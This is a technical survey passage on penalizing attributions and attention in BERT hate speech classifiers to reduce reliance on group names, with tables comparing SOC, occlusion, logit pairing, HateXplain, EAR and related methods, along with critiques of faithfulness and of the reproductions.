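All five F1 scores are within two points of each other. Kennedy and colleagues also describe an improvement in F1 here, but the difference between 55.55 and 55.44 is negligible. The stronger SOC penalty and plain occlusion each gain about three points on news, or roughly two standard errors.

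SOC also made results more consistent between training runs. With α = 0.1, the standard deviation of F1 fell from 3.1 to 1.3 on Gab and from 2.9 to 1.1 on Stormfront. Recall had varied most between runs of ordinary BERT (by 7.0 points on Gab and 8.1 on Stormfront), and SOC cut this variation by more than half. Perhaps some runs of BERT rely on group names far more than others do.

The penalty did not clearly help a classifier detect hate on a site it wasn't trained on. When trained on Gab and tested on Stormfront, BERT had an F1 of 42.84, and every alternative scored lower, from 39.10 for word removal to 41.88 for the weaker SOC penalty. When trained on Stormfront and tested on Gab, BERT had an F1 of 53.80 and every alternative scored higher, up to 56.90 for plain occlusion, but BERT's scores varied by 5.5 points from run to run.

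Kennedy and colleagues also ranked all the words in the Gab test set by average SOC attribution, before and after adding the penalty. Before, the top 20 included "jews", "islam", "muslim", "mexican" and "homosexuality" alongside slurs. With the penalty, "muslim" fell by 1,855 places and "homosexuality" by 1,368. "Mosques" and "muhammad", which were not on the list of penalized words, fell by 260 and 635, so the penalty apparently affected related words too. "Poisoned", "infection", "rotting" and "traitor" moved into the top 20, as did "stayed", which rose by 5,606 places and has no obvious connection to hate. The lower ranks of the listed words are weak evidence that the classifier relies on them less, because the ranking uses the same kind of attribution that the penalty pushes towards zero. The news test is better evidence because it uses only the classifier's decisions.

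Even the penalized classifiers could not reason across sentences. Kennedy and colleagues cite a Gab post that says Donald Trump was criticized for insulting Haiti, El Salvador and Africa, and then adds that he was only telling the truth. To recognize this as prejudice, a classifier has to connect the two sentences.

### Why averaging might preserve context

Kennedy and colleagues suggest that SOC beats word removal because it still lets the classifier use a group name in combination with its context. For example, an invented classifier with only two relevant words could start from a score of −1.5, add 2 for "Muslim", add 1 for "vermin", and add another 1.5 if both occur. It flags any text with a score above 0.

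A harmless sentence about a Muslim neighbour scores −1.5 + 2 = 0.5, a false positive. A post that calls Muslims vermin scores −1.5 + 2 + 1 + 1.5 = 3 and is correctly flagged. A farmer's complaint about vermin in the barn scores −1.5 + 1 = −0.5 and is correctly left unflagged.

Plain occlusion gives "Muslim" an attribution of 2 in the harmless sentence and 3.5 in the hateful post. Suppose training pushes both attributions to zero while the other weights stay fixed. In the harmless sentence, the attribution is the weight of "Muslim", so this weight has to be 0. In the hateful post, the attribution is that weight plus an extra 1.5 for the combination, so the extra has to be 0 as well. The classifier now gives every text the same score with or without "Muslim". The hateful post scores −1.5 + 1 = −0.5, so the classifier misses it.

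SOC replaces the neighbouring words before it measures a word's attribution. Suppose the language model writes a hostile word next to "Muslim" in 10% of its rewrites. The attribution of "Muslim" is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 2.15 in both texts, because the original neighbours are gone. Setting this attribution to zero does not determine both the weight of "Muslim" and the extra score it gets next to a hostile word. If the extra score stays at 1.5, the weight becomes −0.15.

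| Text contains | Original score | Occlusion at zero | SOC at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Muslim" | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.65 |
| "vermin" | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| both | 3.0 | −0.5 | 0.85 |

With SOC, the classifier passes the harmless sentence and still flags the hateful post.

This depends on how often the language model writes a hostile neighbour. If it does so with probability q, the weight of "Muslim" has to fall to −1.5q, and the hateful post scores 1 − 1.5q, so the classifier misses the post again when q is above 2/3. Jin and colleagues trained their language model on the same texts as the classifier, and one trained on Gab would probably write hostile neighbours for "Muslim" fairly often.

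If "vermin" falls outside the window, it stays in place in every rewrite, and SOC penalizes the combination as plain occlusion does. Using few rewrites also penalizes the combination, which pushes the extra score down slightly. With q = 0.1, a set of five rewrites contains no hostile word 59% of the time, so the measured attribution varies between sets. Because the penalty squares the attribution, this variation adds an average of q(1 − q)/5 times the square of the extra score, here 0.04, to a penalty of 4.62.

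### Where the Gab results do not fit

On Gab, the classifier trained with plain occlusion found slightly more hateful posts than BERT did, although the example would lead us to expect it to miss more. Its recall was 69.72 against BERT's 66.83, but its precision was lower. The precision and recall figures imply that it flagged about 169 of the 1,214 harmless test posts, compared with 107 for BERT.

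The likely problem is the assumption that the other weights stay fixed, since they change in real training. Once "Muslim" no longer counts, the classifier can still catch the hateful post if the weight of "vermin" rises from 1 to 2.35, which brings the post's score back to 0.85. The farmer's complaint then also scores 0.85. On Gab, a false alarm like this added less to the loss than a missed hateful post, because hateful posts counted ten times as much.

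But this cannot be the whole explanation. Word removal puts the same pressure on the remaining words, with the same weighting, but it lost recall and raised about as many false alarms as BERT. SOC also lost precision, flagging about 143 harmless posts with α = 1.0. As expected from the example, plain occlusion lost recall on Stormfront, from 54.43 to 51.10, though the difference is small compared with the variation between runs.

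Comparing the two penalties at α = 0.1 is also misleading, because the same α does not make them equally strong. Plain occlusion measures a larger attribution wherever a group name and a hostile word reinforce each other, so its penalty is larger. It is fairer to compare settings with about the same news accuracy, plain occlusion at 89.43% and SOC with α = 1.0 at 90.06%. SOC's F1 is 2.5 points higher in that comparison, about two standard errors, which modestly supports the argument about context.

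### Pairing a text with its altered copy

For a single listed word, the plain occlusion penalty is

α [s(x) − s(x \ w)]²

The penalty is the squared difference between the classifier's scores for the original text and for a copy with the word masked. Training reduces it by moving both scores toward each other. On a hateful post, this lowers the post's score and raises the score of the copy without the group name. SOC does the same with the mean score of the rewritten texts and the mean score of their masked versions.

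Seen this way, the penalty is a close relative of a method that never mentions explanations. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, replace each identity term in a comment with another one at random and penalize the change in score. They call this counterfactual logit pairing:

total loss = task loss + λ Σ_x |s(x) − s(x′)|

where x′ is the comment with the swapped terms. They adapted the idea from research on making classifiers robust to adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a model.

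Whether the altered copy masks a word or swaps it for another matters more than whether the penalty uses a square or an absolute value. Suppose a classifier adds 2 to the score for every group name. Swapping "gay" for "straight" leaves the score unchanged, so the pairing penalty is zero, while the occlusion penalty is 4α for each name. Logit pairing penalizes only differences between groups, so the task loss determines how much group names in general raise the score.

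Garg and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 160,000 Wikipedia comments and tested them on comments from another forum. The ordinary classifier gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity probability of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" 0.02. A classifier trained with one placeholder in place of all identity terms gave both sentences 0.61, so it also classified the one about straight people as toxic. A classifier trained with logit pairing (λ = 5) gave both 0.14.

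On short non-toxic comments, swapping one listed term for another changed the ordinary classifier's probability by 0.140 on average. Logit pairing reduced this to 0.007 with λ = 1 and 0.002 with λ = 5. Adding swapped copies to the training data, with their original labels, reduced it only to 0.127. AUC on ordinary comments stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method. The average change fell much less, from 0.091 to 0.076, for 12 terms that Garg and colleagues had kept off the training list.

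Among toxic test comments with identity terms, the classifier trained with λ = 5 missed 83 that the ordinary classifier had caught, and caught 20 that the ordinary one had missed. One of the paper's authors read the 83 and judged that swapping the group could change the correct label in 27 of them. For example, "That's so gay" is an insult, but "That's so straight" is not. None of the 20 newly caught comments had this problem.

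Garg and colleagues expected such cases to be rarer in harmless comments, so they also tried applying the penalty only to those. The classifier still treated groups more alike in toxic comments, where the average change in score fell from 0.241 to 0.029 with λ = 1. Training had made the embeddings of the identity terms more alike. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was 0.81 with λ = 5, compared with 0.25 in the ordinary classifier. A penalty on some texts can thus change how the classifier handles a word in other texts too. The same could happen with occlusion, although BERT has more layers in which context can separate the uses of a word.

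Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, tried to pair texts only when the swap preserves the meaning. They computed the probability of each sentence with GPT-2, an early language model, and kept a swap only if the new sentence was at least as probable as the original. Replacing "Muslim" in a sentence about terrorism usually makes the sentence less probable because GPT-2 has learned the stereotype, so the method drops that swap. Annotators choosing between two swaps picked the same one as the model only 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

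On Gab, the filtered pairing matched ordinary BERT's F1 (73.31 and 73.30), while masking the terms gave 71.24. The false positive rate on news also varied less from group to group, with a standard deviation of 2.4 instead of 6.6. On Stormfront, the filtered pairing raised F1 from 78.52 to 81.99. But pairing each text with a copy in which a random word replaced the group name did nearly as well on Stormfront, with an F1 of 80.62 and even less variation on news, so the filter added little there. *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version with a smaller network, reports that the filtered pairing lowered F1 on Stormfront from 53.38 to 49.60, slightly below the 50.63 for masking. Neither paper compares these methods with the SOC penalty.

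### The 2021 reproduction

Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reran Kennedy and colleagues' experiments, mostly with the original code and with data from the original team. Their results for Gab are laid out like the table above.

| Trained on Gab, rerun | Precision | Recall | F1 | News accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 64.91 | 57.67 | 60.14 | 70.48 |
| Word removal | 59.76 | 55.98 | 57.84 | 84.35 |
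| Occlusion, α = 0.1 | 49.78 | 60.34 | 56.45 | 90.23 |
| SOC, α = 0.1 | 62.48 | 66.21 | 64.24 | 74.56 |

Every F1 is five to eight points lower than in the original, but the methods rank in nearly the same order. SOC again has the best F1 and the smallest gain on news. Plain occlusion again loses precision and gains recall, so the odd result on Gab is less likely to have been an accident. Purohit and colleagues did not run SOC on Gab with α = 1.0, the setting that matched word removal on news in the original.

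Some of their conclusions do not follow from their numbers. Their table shows SOC ten points ahead of word removal in recall on Gab (66.21 against 55.98), slightly more than the nine points in the original, yet they write that they could not confirm this advantage. They write that they did confirm the improvements on Stormfront, but there the SOC penalty with α = 1.0 moved F1 from 56.54 to 56.93, and news accuracy fell from 91.87% to 90.86%, whereas the original had found a three-point rise. They also report confirming the method's average scores, but they averaged over four Stormfront rows, two of which are ordinary BERT and word removal.

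Purohit and colleagues describe the figures in their rerun as averages over ten runs, but also write that they lacked the time to run SOC several times. The F1 they report for plain occlusion on Gab, 56.45, cannot be an average over the same runs as the precision and recall, which allow an F1 of at most 54.55. On their older graphics card, SOC took 1.6 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 3.9 times in the original.

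Purohit and colleagues also tried the penalties on a new set of Twitter posts, 6,555 of them for training. F1 was 51.58 for BERT, 49.35 for word removal, 66.38 for SOC with α = 1.0 and 69.09 for plain occlusion. Nearly all of the gain came from precision, which rose from 49% to 81% with SOC and to 85% with occlusion. Both gains are far larger than those on Gab or Stormfront, and plain occlusion had the opposite effect on Gab. They do not explain the Twitter result, and it is hard to trust without another rerun on the same posts.

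## Deciding which words to penalize

Every penalty described so far needs a list of words chosen in advance. The penalty applies only to those words, so whoever writes the list decides which words the classifier is trained not to rely on.

### What lists of group names leave out

Most lists start with the names of social groups, as do the 25 terms that Kennedy and colleagues picked from their ranking of Gab words and the 50 that Dixon and colleagues used in their templates. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) prints both lists, which share only nine terms. The Kennedy list has "jews", "muslims" and "women" but no Asian group and no disability. The Dixon list has "taoist", "blind" and "deaf" but not "jews", "muslims" or "women", probably because a template such as "I am a ... person" needs an adjective.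 Neither list has "refugee", "immigrant", "arab" or "hindu".

These gaps come from how the lists were made. A ranking computed on Gab posts can only turn up groups that Gab users often wrote about, and a list written in advance can only contain groups its writers thought of.

Spelling causes more gaps. The Dixon list has the misspelling "millenial" but not "millennial". The Kennedy list has "muslims" but not "moslems", an older spelling that is common in hateful posts on Gab and Twitter. The SOC penalty and logit pairing also affected unlisted words, but much less than listed ones.

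Neither list contains outright slurs. Leaving them out makes sense where a slur is good evidence of hate, but it doesn't help people who use a slur about their own group in a friendly way.

Lists also go out of date. Bose, Aletras and colleagues argue in *Dynamically Refined Regularization for Improving Cross-corpora Hate Speech Detection* (2022) that experts have to update them regularly because new terms keep appearing, but they do not measure how quickly a list loses coverage.

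Attanasio and colleagues tested what happens when a list omits the relevant group. They trained BERT with the SOC penalty on 4,000 English tweets labelled for misogyny, once with the Kennedy list and once with "woman" and "women" removed from it. On template sentences about women, half of them hateful, AUC was 71.0 without any penalty, 78.1 with the full list and 68.6 with the shortened one. On real tweets, F1 for the hateful class was 70.2, 60.5 and 43.7, respectively. The penalty with the shortened list therefore did worse than no penalty, although the size of the drop is uncertain. They report a standard deviation of 37% over ten runs with SOC, and with that much variation a ten-point difference could be chance.

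### Words that annotators marked

Annotators can also mark the evidence in each post. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 9,055 tweets and 11,093 Gab posts that contained words from a hate speech lexicon. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and named the groups it targeted. If most of them called a post hateful or offensive, two or three workers then marked the words that justified the label, which are called the post's rationale. They marked about 5.5 words per post on average, and the average post in the dataset has 23.4 words.

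The workers agreed only moderately on the labels (Krippendorff's α was 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Mathew and colleagues left out of the analysis the 919 posts for which all three workers chose different labels. They also dropped any group that fewer than 100 posts targeted. The ten remaining groups include refugees and Arabs but not Hindus, Buddhists or Christians.

Mathew and colleagues used the marks to train BERT's attention. Each layer of BERT builds a new representation of every token as a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the text, and the attention weights determine how much each one contributes. The classifier's decision depends on a special token at the start of the text. Mathew and colleagues trained that token's attention in the last layer towards the marked words.

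The table uses an invented hateful post to show how they set the target. They average the annotators' marks for each word and apply a softmax, which turns the averages into positive weights that add up to 1. A lower temperature τ concentrates the weights on the marked words.

| | Those | Muslims | are | all | vermin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of annotators who marked it | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
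| Target with τ = 1 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Target with τ = 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.83 |

With g_i as the target for word i and a_i as the model's attention to it, the loss is

total loss = task loss − λ Σ_i g_i log a_i

Mathew and colleagues found that λ = 100 gave the best classification. Normal posts have no marks, so every word gets the same target. In "My Muslim neighbour baked bread", the target for each of the five words is 0.2. If the model puts 0.8 of its attention on "Muslim" and 0.05 on each other word, the attention loss is 2.44, compared with 1.61 for even attention. Multiplied by 100, the difference adds 83 to the total loss. In harmless posts, the attention loss discourages the model from concentrating its attention on a group name, even if nobody has listed that name as a word to penalize.

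To measure bias, Mathew and colleagues computed three AUCs for each group. The subgroup AUC measures how well the model separates toxic (hateful or offensive) posts about the group from normal posts about it. The false alarm AUC compares normal posts about the group with toxic posts that do not mention it, and the missed hate AUC compares toxic posts about the group with normal posts that do not mention it. They combined each AUC across the ten groups with a power mean that gives more weight to the groups with the lowest scores.

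Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, later trained BERT on the same marks with a different loss. They penalized the squared distance between the marks and the attention of a single head, one of the parallel sets of attention weights in a layer. They applied this penalty only to hateful and offensive posts. The last column below shows how well the words the model attends to match the words people marked.

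| BERT trained on | Macro F1 | Subgroup AUC | False alarm AUC | Missed hate AUC | Match with marks (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.674 | 0.762 | 0.709 | 0.757 | 0.497 |
| Labels and marks, Mathew and colleagues | 0.687 | 0.807 | 0.745 | 0.763 | 0.411 |
| Labels and marks, Eilertsen and colleagues | 0.682 | 0.714 | 0.718 | 0.835 | 0.651 |

When Mathew and colleagues trained BERT on marks, all three bias measures improved. They write that this happened for every model, but in their table the false alarm AUC of a smaller recurrent network fell from 0.662 to 0.636. They don't report how much results varied between runs, so the smaller differences may mean little.

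The model from Eilertsen and colleagues matched the marks much better but was worse than ordinary BERT at separating toxic from normal posts about the same group. They call their score of 0.714 comparable to the earlier method's 0.807, but a nine-point gap is too large for that description. The gap may exist because their loss has no target for harmless posts, the part of the earlier loss that discourages fixating on group names. The two papers also split the data separately, so their test posts may differ.

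### Rewarding the right words

Training on annotators' rationales can increase a classifier's reliance on a word that a word list would penalize. In HateXplain, the three content words annotators marked most often in hateful posts were a slur for black people, a slur for Jews and "moslems", and "white" was among the top three in offensive posts. The Kennedy list penalizes reliance on "white" in every post, whereas HateXplain rewards attention to it in posts where annotators marked it and spreads attention evenly in normal posts. HateXplain's approach is closer to the stated aim of matching a group name with its context.

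Rewarding chosen words also steers the model toward them. A penalty on "Muslim" lets the classifier replace it with any other word that predicts the label, including another that it shouldn't rely on. Ross and colleagues object to rewarding gradients because nobody knows how large they should be. This matters less for attention weights, which add up to 1, so raising the weight of one word lowers the total weight of the others.

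Someone can write a word list in an afternoon, but HateXplain needed workers to mark words in about 11,400 posts. They only marked posts that most of them had called hateful or offensive, so the marks don't show what makes a harmless post harmless. If workers see a group name as part of the insult, the model learns that too. Even if the model attends to the marked words, it may not base its decisions on them.

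### Spreading attention without marks

Attanasio and colleagues dropped both lists and marks. Their method, entropy-based attention regularization (EAR), encourages every token in every post to draw on a wide context. They average a layer's attention weights over its heads and apply a softmax, which gives token i a weight a_ij for each token j. The entropy

H_i = −Σ_j a_ij log a_ij

measures how widely token i spreads its attention. In a text of 20 tokens it reaches its maximum, log 20 ≈ 3.00, when all the weights are equal. The loss is

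total loss = task loss − α Σ_l H^l

where H^l is the average entropy over all tokens in layer l. The minus sign means that training raises the entropy. Here the designers decide what counts as a wrong reason, through a general rule against narrow context. The rule applies to real insults as much as to group names.

With α = 0.01, the penalty is very weak. The averaged attention weights already add up to 1, so the extra softmax flattens them. In a text of 20 tokens, a token that attends to just one other still gets an entropy of 2.95. Over 12 layers, going from the narrowest to the widest attention changes the loss by about 0.005. The task loss is 0.11 on a text the classifier gets right with 90% confidence, so the penalty can hardly matter until the classifier has almost memorized its training data.

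Attanasio and colleagues compared EAR with the SOC penalty on three sets of tweets. Two are about misogyny, one in English and one in Italian. The third, MLMA, covers hate against many groups, and 88% of its tweets are hateful. For Italian, they translated the Kennedy list with Google Translate. They measured subgroup AUC on template sentences and F1 for the hateful class on real tweets, and averaged both over ten runs.

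| Data | Training | Subgroup AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny, English | BERT | 71.0 | 70.2 |
| | SOC penalty | 78.1 | 60.5 |
| | EAR | 80.1 | 70.8 |
| Misogyny, Italian | BERT | 47.3 | 83.6 |
| | SOC penalty, translated list | 45.5 | 81.7 |
| | EAR | 48.6 | 84.7 |
| MLMA | BERT | 69.4 | 70.1 |
| | SOC penalty | 56.2 | 86.2 |
| | EAR | 74.3 | 91.9 |

EAR had the highest subgroup AUC and F1 on all three. On English misogyny, SOC did slightly better than EAR on the false alarm AUC (76.6 against 75.2).

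Some of these results are weaker than they look. In Italian, every method scores below 50 on the templates, which is worse than guessing, so their ranking there means little. On MLMA, a classifier that flagged every tweet would have an F1 of about 94.

The setup of the comparison also favours EAR. Attanasio and colleagues tuned EAR's settings but ran SOC with the settings that Kennedy and colleagues had published for other data. They trained EAR for 20 passes without stopping early, while ordinary BERT stopped when its validation loss no longer improved. Ten runs took 22 hours with EAR and 7 with ordinary BERT, and they write that the penalty itself adds little time, so BERT seems to have had about a third as much training. Since the penalty is so weak, part of EAR's gain may come from the longer training.

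Attention entropy can also help in choosing words for a list. After ordinary training, Attanasio and colleagues ranked words by their average entropy, assuming that the classifier had overfitted to the words with the lowest values. For English misogyny detection, the ten lowest included "girls" and "stupid" but also "trying". In the MLMA dataset, "okay" ranked alongside racial slurs. They advise against building new models on these words alone.

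### Advice written by annotators

Marking a word can show that it matters, but not that it matters only next to another word. In *Refining Language Models with Compositional Explanations*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2021) let annotators specify such conditions. They started with a classifier trained on Stormfront or on HatEval, a collection of tweets about women and immigrants, and adapted it to Gab.

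An annotator sees a Gab post with its SOC attributions shown as a heat map, labels the post and describes any attribution that looks wrong. In one example, the classifier missed a hateful post that called Sweden a failure. The annotator advised making "Sweden" neutral and letting "failure" count more towards hate. A parser turns the description into a logical rule, and a program looks for unlabelled posts that fit the rule, allowing synonyms. Each matched post gets the annotator's label, a target of 0 for every attribution that should fall, and a target of 1 for every one that should rise. The penalty is the squared distance between the attributions and their targets.

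The targets can also apply to an interaction score, which is the attribution of one word minus its attribution when another word is masked. In the invented classifier with two relevant words, this score is the extra 1.5 for "Muslim" and "vermin" appearing together. An annotator can ask for less weight on "Muslim" alone and more on the combination, which a list of single words can't express.

Three computer science students labelled 285 Gab posts and wrote 40 explanations for the Stormfront classifier in 94 minutes. With synonyms allowed, the explanations matched 278 posts, but only 66% of the labels for those posts were correct. For HatEval, 34 explanations took 80 minutes.

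The table gives results for a large version of BERT, with F1 measured on Gab. The gap is Dixon and colleagues' summed false positive gap, so lower is better. The second row shows the strongest alternative use of the same working time, labeling random Gab posts and training on them while keeping the model's predictions close to the old ones.

| Classifier | F1, from Stormfront | Gap | F1, from HatEval | Gap |
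|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before refinement | 41.9 | 17.1 | 31.4 | 124.3 |
| Random labelled posts | 48.8 | 23.4 | 43.3 | 132.7 |
| Attribution advice only | 45.7 | 0.5 | 37.5 | 55.5 |
| Advice and matched labels | 52.2 | 10.0 | 46.1 | 15.3 |
| All Gab training labels | 53.8 | 142.3 | 52.5 | 98.0 |

With an hour and a half of advice, the Stormfront classifier performed almost as well as one trained on every Gab label, and its gap between groups was much smaller. The fairness result was less reliable with RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. Advice and matched labels together raised RoBERTa's gap from 43.8 to 77.5 when it started from Stormfront, and from 61.6 to 97.8 when it started from HatEval. Advice alone lowered the gap for both models and both starting points, so the matched labels may have caused the increase.

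Adding interaction targets to the attribution targets helped little. In a separate test on the smaller BERT, it raised F1 on Gab from 44.6 to 45.7 for transfer from Stormfront and from 36.8 to 39.9 for transfer from HatEval. Both increases are smaller than the variation between runs, and the gap between groups widened both times.

### Finding words from the classifier's mistakes

Bose and colleagues looked for the words automatically. They assumed that a word is probably peculiar to the training corpus if it strongly affects the classifier there and also causes mistakes on another corpus. For example, one of their classifiers flagged "Genocide is never ok" and "Women are goddesses".

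Their method needs about 1,000 labelled texts from the new corpus. After each pass through the training data, it builds a new list in three steps:

1. It averages every word's attribution over the training corpus and keeps the 500 highest words for each class.
2. In each new text that the classifier wrongly flagged, it takes the words with the highest attributions, and drops any that also rank high in correctly flagged texts.
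3. It keeps the remaining words that are also among the 500 highest for the hateful class.

It repeats the last two steps for missed hate, using the 500 highest-ranked words for the harmless class. In the next pass, the loss includes the squared attributions of all words on the new list.

The lists contain words that people would be unlikely to list in advance. For a classifier trained on HatEval and tested on Dynamic, a collection of texts that people wrote to fool classifiers, they included "refugee" and "migrants", which are in neither of the fixed lists, along with "conservative", "countries" and "genocide". For missed hate, they included "hitler", "plague" and "gorgeous". Penalizing "plague" may be a problem because calling people a plague is a common way to dehumanize them, and the penalty pushes the word's attribution towards zero whether it is positive or negative.

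A group name can also make a text look harmless to a classifier. Bose and colleagues trained another classifier on the Waseem collection of tweets after most of its racist tweets had disappeared from Twitter. In the remaining data, words such as "chinese" and "lesbian" occurred mostly in harmless tweets, and the classifier missed hate that contained them.

Bose and colleagues tested all six transfers between the three corpora. The table gives the average macro F1 across them, and its ranges cover three ways of measuring attribution.

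| Method | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|
| BERT without a penalty | 57.3 |
| SOC penalty, all Kennedy terms | 54.3 |
| SOC penalty, terms chosen per corpus | 56.0 |
| Combined fixed lists, other attribution methods | 57.6 to 58.8 |
| Automatic list | 58.4 to 58.9 |
| Automatic list plus fixed lists | 58.8 to 59.0 |

The automatic list scored 1 to 2 points higher than BERT and at most 1.3 points higher than the fixed lists with the same attribution method. Results for individual transfers often varied by 1 to 4 points between runs. Average macro F1 on the original corpus fell from 71.3 to between 68.2 and 69.4. Bose and colleagues expected this drop because they chose the models for the new corpus.

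They do not report what would have happened if they had added the 1,000 labelled texts to the training data instead. That comparison matters because the labels on those texts determine which words the method treats as wrong reasons. If the annotators wrongly label a harmless post about refugees as hateful and the classifier does too, the method will not count this as a mistake, and "refugee" may never reach the list.

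### Patterns proposed by a language model

A language model can also suggest candidates. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gives a model batches of training texts without their labels and asks it for surface patterns that should not matter to the task. The model writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text. This allows patterns more complex than a single word, such as a high overlap in wording between two sentences.

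The method then checks whether each pattern occurs with a particular label more often than chance, and repeats the check on held-out texts. A correlation in the data does not show that a classifier uses the pattern, so two more tests follow. The first checks whether the classifier predicts the label associated with the pattern unusually often on texts that have the pattern but not that label. For the patterns that pass, GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, and a second language model checks the rewrites. If the classifier's probability for that label drops clearly, the method counts the pattern as one the classifier relies on.

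Without the extra tests, a list built from correlations alone would have forbidden patterns that the classifier was not using. On a dataset where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, nine of the ten candidate patterns passed the tests for BERT and six passed for RoBERTa. On film reviews, none passed.

Ravuru and Srivastava retrain the classifier's last layer on texts balanced so that each pattern occurs equally often with every label, rather than putting the patterns into an attribution penalty. On CivilComments, a large collection of online comments, they measured accuracy separately for 16 combinations of label and identity group. The lowest of the 16 accuracies was 70.1%, the same as when they balanced the texts using human annotations of which groups each comment mentions.

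The same list could supply the words for a penalty, but language models would then largely determine what counts as a wrong reason. One classifies patterns as relevant or irrelevant to the task, and another checks whether a rewrite has kept the meaning. Both judgements are difficult for group names. Removing "Muslims" from "Muslims are vermin" changes who is insulted, and the sentence may no longer count as hate speech.

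## Does a smaller attribution mean the word matters less?

A penalty on attributions works as intended only if the attributions are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the classifier uses. If they are, lowering the attribution of "Muslim" should also lower the classifier's reliance on the word. Under the testable definition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), an attribution is faithful to a model if it predicts, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes under a stated set of alterations to the input. The model must also have been trained on inputs with such alterations, because otherwise its response to them may be erratic.

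Under this definition, an attribution method is faithful to a particular model. Jin and colleagues checked SOC on a BERT that they had trained without any penalty. Training with a penalty produces a different network, which may reach low attributions in any way that lowers the loss. The penalty can therefore make a previously faithful method unfaithful. To check whether it has, researchers have to examine the finished classifier with something other than the attribution they penalized.

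### Training on one attribution and checking with others

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, ran such a check on film reviews. They trained BigBird-RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that can read long texts, to label 6,920 sentences as positive or negative. A rule based on people's sentiment ratings of individual phrases marked the words that justify each label. The explanation loss was the mean absolute difference between the model's attributions and these marks. This training rewards attributions that match the marked words, whereas Kennedy and colleagues penalized attributions to words the classifier should not rely on. Both methods make the same assumption about faithfulness.

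They trained with three kinds of attribution: attention in the top layer, which Mathew and colleagues had also used for HateXplain; attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers; and input × gradient, which multiplies a word's embedding by its gradient. They checked the results with two methods they never trained on, ALTI and DecompX, which trace each word's contribution through the layers. These two had ranked the important words best in tests that deleted words from the ordinary classifier's input and recorded the change in its output.

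Top-layer attention covers only the last step of the computation, when the vector at each position has already absorbed information from other words. Suppose the classifier puts 90% of its top-layer attention on "bread" and 10% on "Muslim", but 60% of the vector at "bread" came from "Muslim" in lower layers. Through both paths, "Muslim" supplies 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 64% of the final mixture. Rollout does this kind of calculation across all layers. A loss on top-layer attention can be satisfied by moving the 10% to other words, without removing what "bread" absorbed from "Muslim" in lower layers.

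Ferreira and colleagues also compared two ways of using the explanation loss. The joint version is the usual sum, task loss + λ × explanation loss, with λ between 0.6 and 1.4. They chose the settings that gave the lowest classification loss. The constrained version minimizes the task loss subject to

explanation loss ≤ b

where b is close to the lowest value that training on the explanation loss alone could reach. This forces the attributions to match the marks about as well as they can, whatever that costs in classification.

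The first four columns of numbers below show how well each attribution picks out the marked words on held-out sentences, as an AUC in percent (50 is chance). The last two give F1 on the original kind of review and the average F1 over four unfamiliar collections (long film reviews, IMDB, Yelp and Amazon). Every number is an average over 15 training runs.

| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | DecompX | F1, familiar | F1, unfamiliar |
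|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 90.1 |
| Joint, on attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| Joint, on rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 57.4 | 94.1 | 90.9 |
| Joint, on input × gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 57.6 | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Constrained, on attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 89.8 |
| Constrained, on rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 88.1 |
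| Constrained, on input × gradient | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 64.8 | 91.6 | 82.0 |

Joint training on attention more than doubled the attention score but did not change the scores for rollout, input × gradient and DecompX. The ALTI score rose a little, from 59.0 to 64.5. In a layer-by-layer comparison, the attention weights had changed only in the top layer. Someone who inspected this classifier's attention would conclude that it had learned to base its decisions on the right words, but the other methods give almost no support for that conclusion.

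Joint training on rollout or input × gradient hardly changed anything, including the attribution it targeted. The explanation loss for rollout stayed at 0.064, twice the 0.032 that training could reach. Raising λ far enough lowered the explanation loss but increased the classification loss, so choosing settings by classification loss had kept it high.

Only the constrained versions with rollout or input × gradient changed the attributions that Ferreira and colleagues had not trained on. With rollout, the DecompX score rose from 57.5 to 81.3. These classifiers did worse at their task, losing about three points on familiar reviews. On unfamiliar reviews, they lost two points with rollout and eight with input × gradient. With input × gradient, F1 on the long film reviews also varied by 15 points between runs.

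Joint training on attention gave the best results on unfamiliar reviews, although the gain was small. It was largest on the long film reviews, where F1 rose from 91.0 to 93.1, about 1.6 standard errors. The spread between runs also fell, from 4.4 to 2.4 points, and Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the method mainly makes badly generalizing runs less common. The gain probably did not come from greater reliance on the marked words, because across runs, a closer match between attributions and marks did not predict a better F1 on unfamiliar reviews. By their detailed scores, constrained training on attention did worse than ordinary training on three of the four collections and about the same on Yelp, although their summary lists it as an improvement on unfamiliar data.

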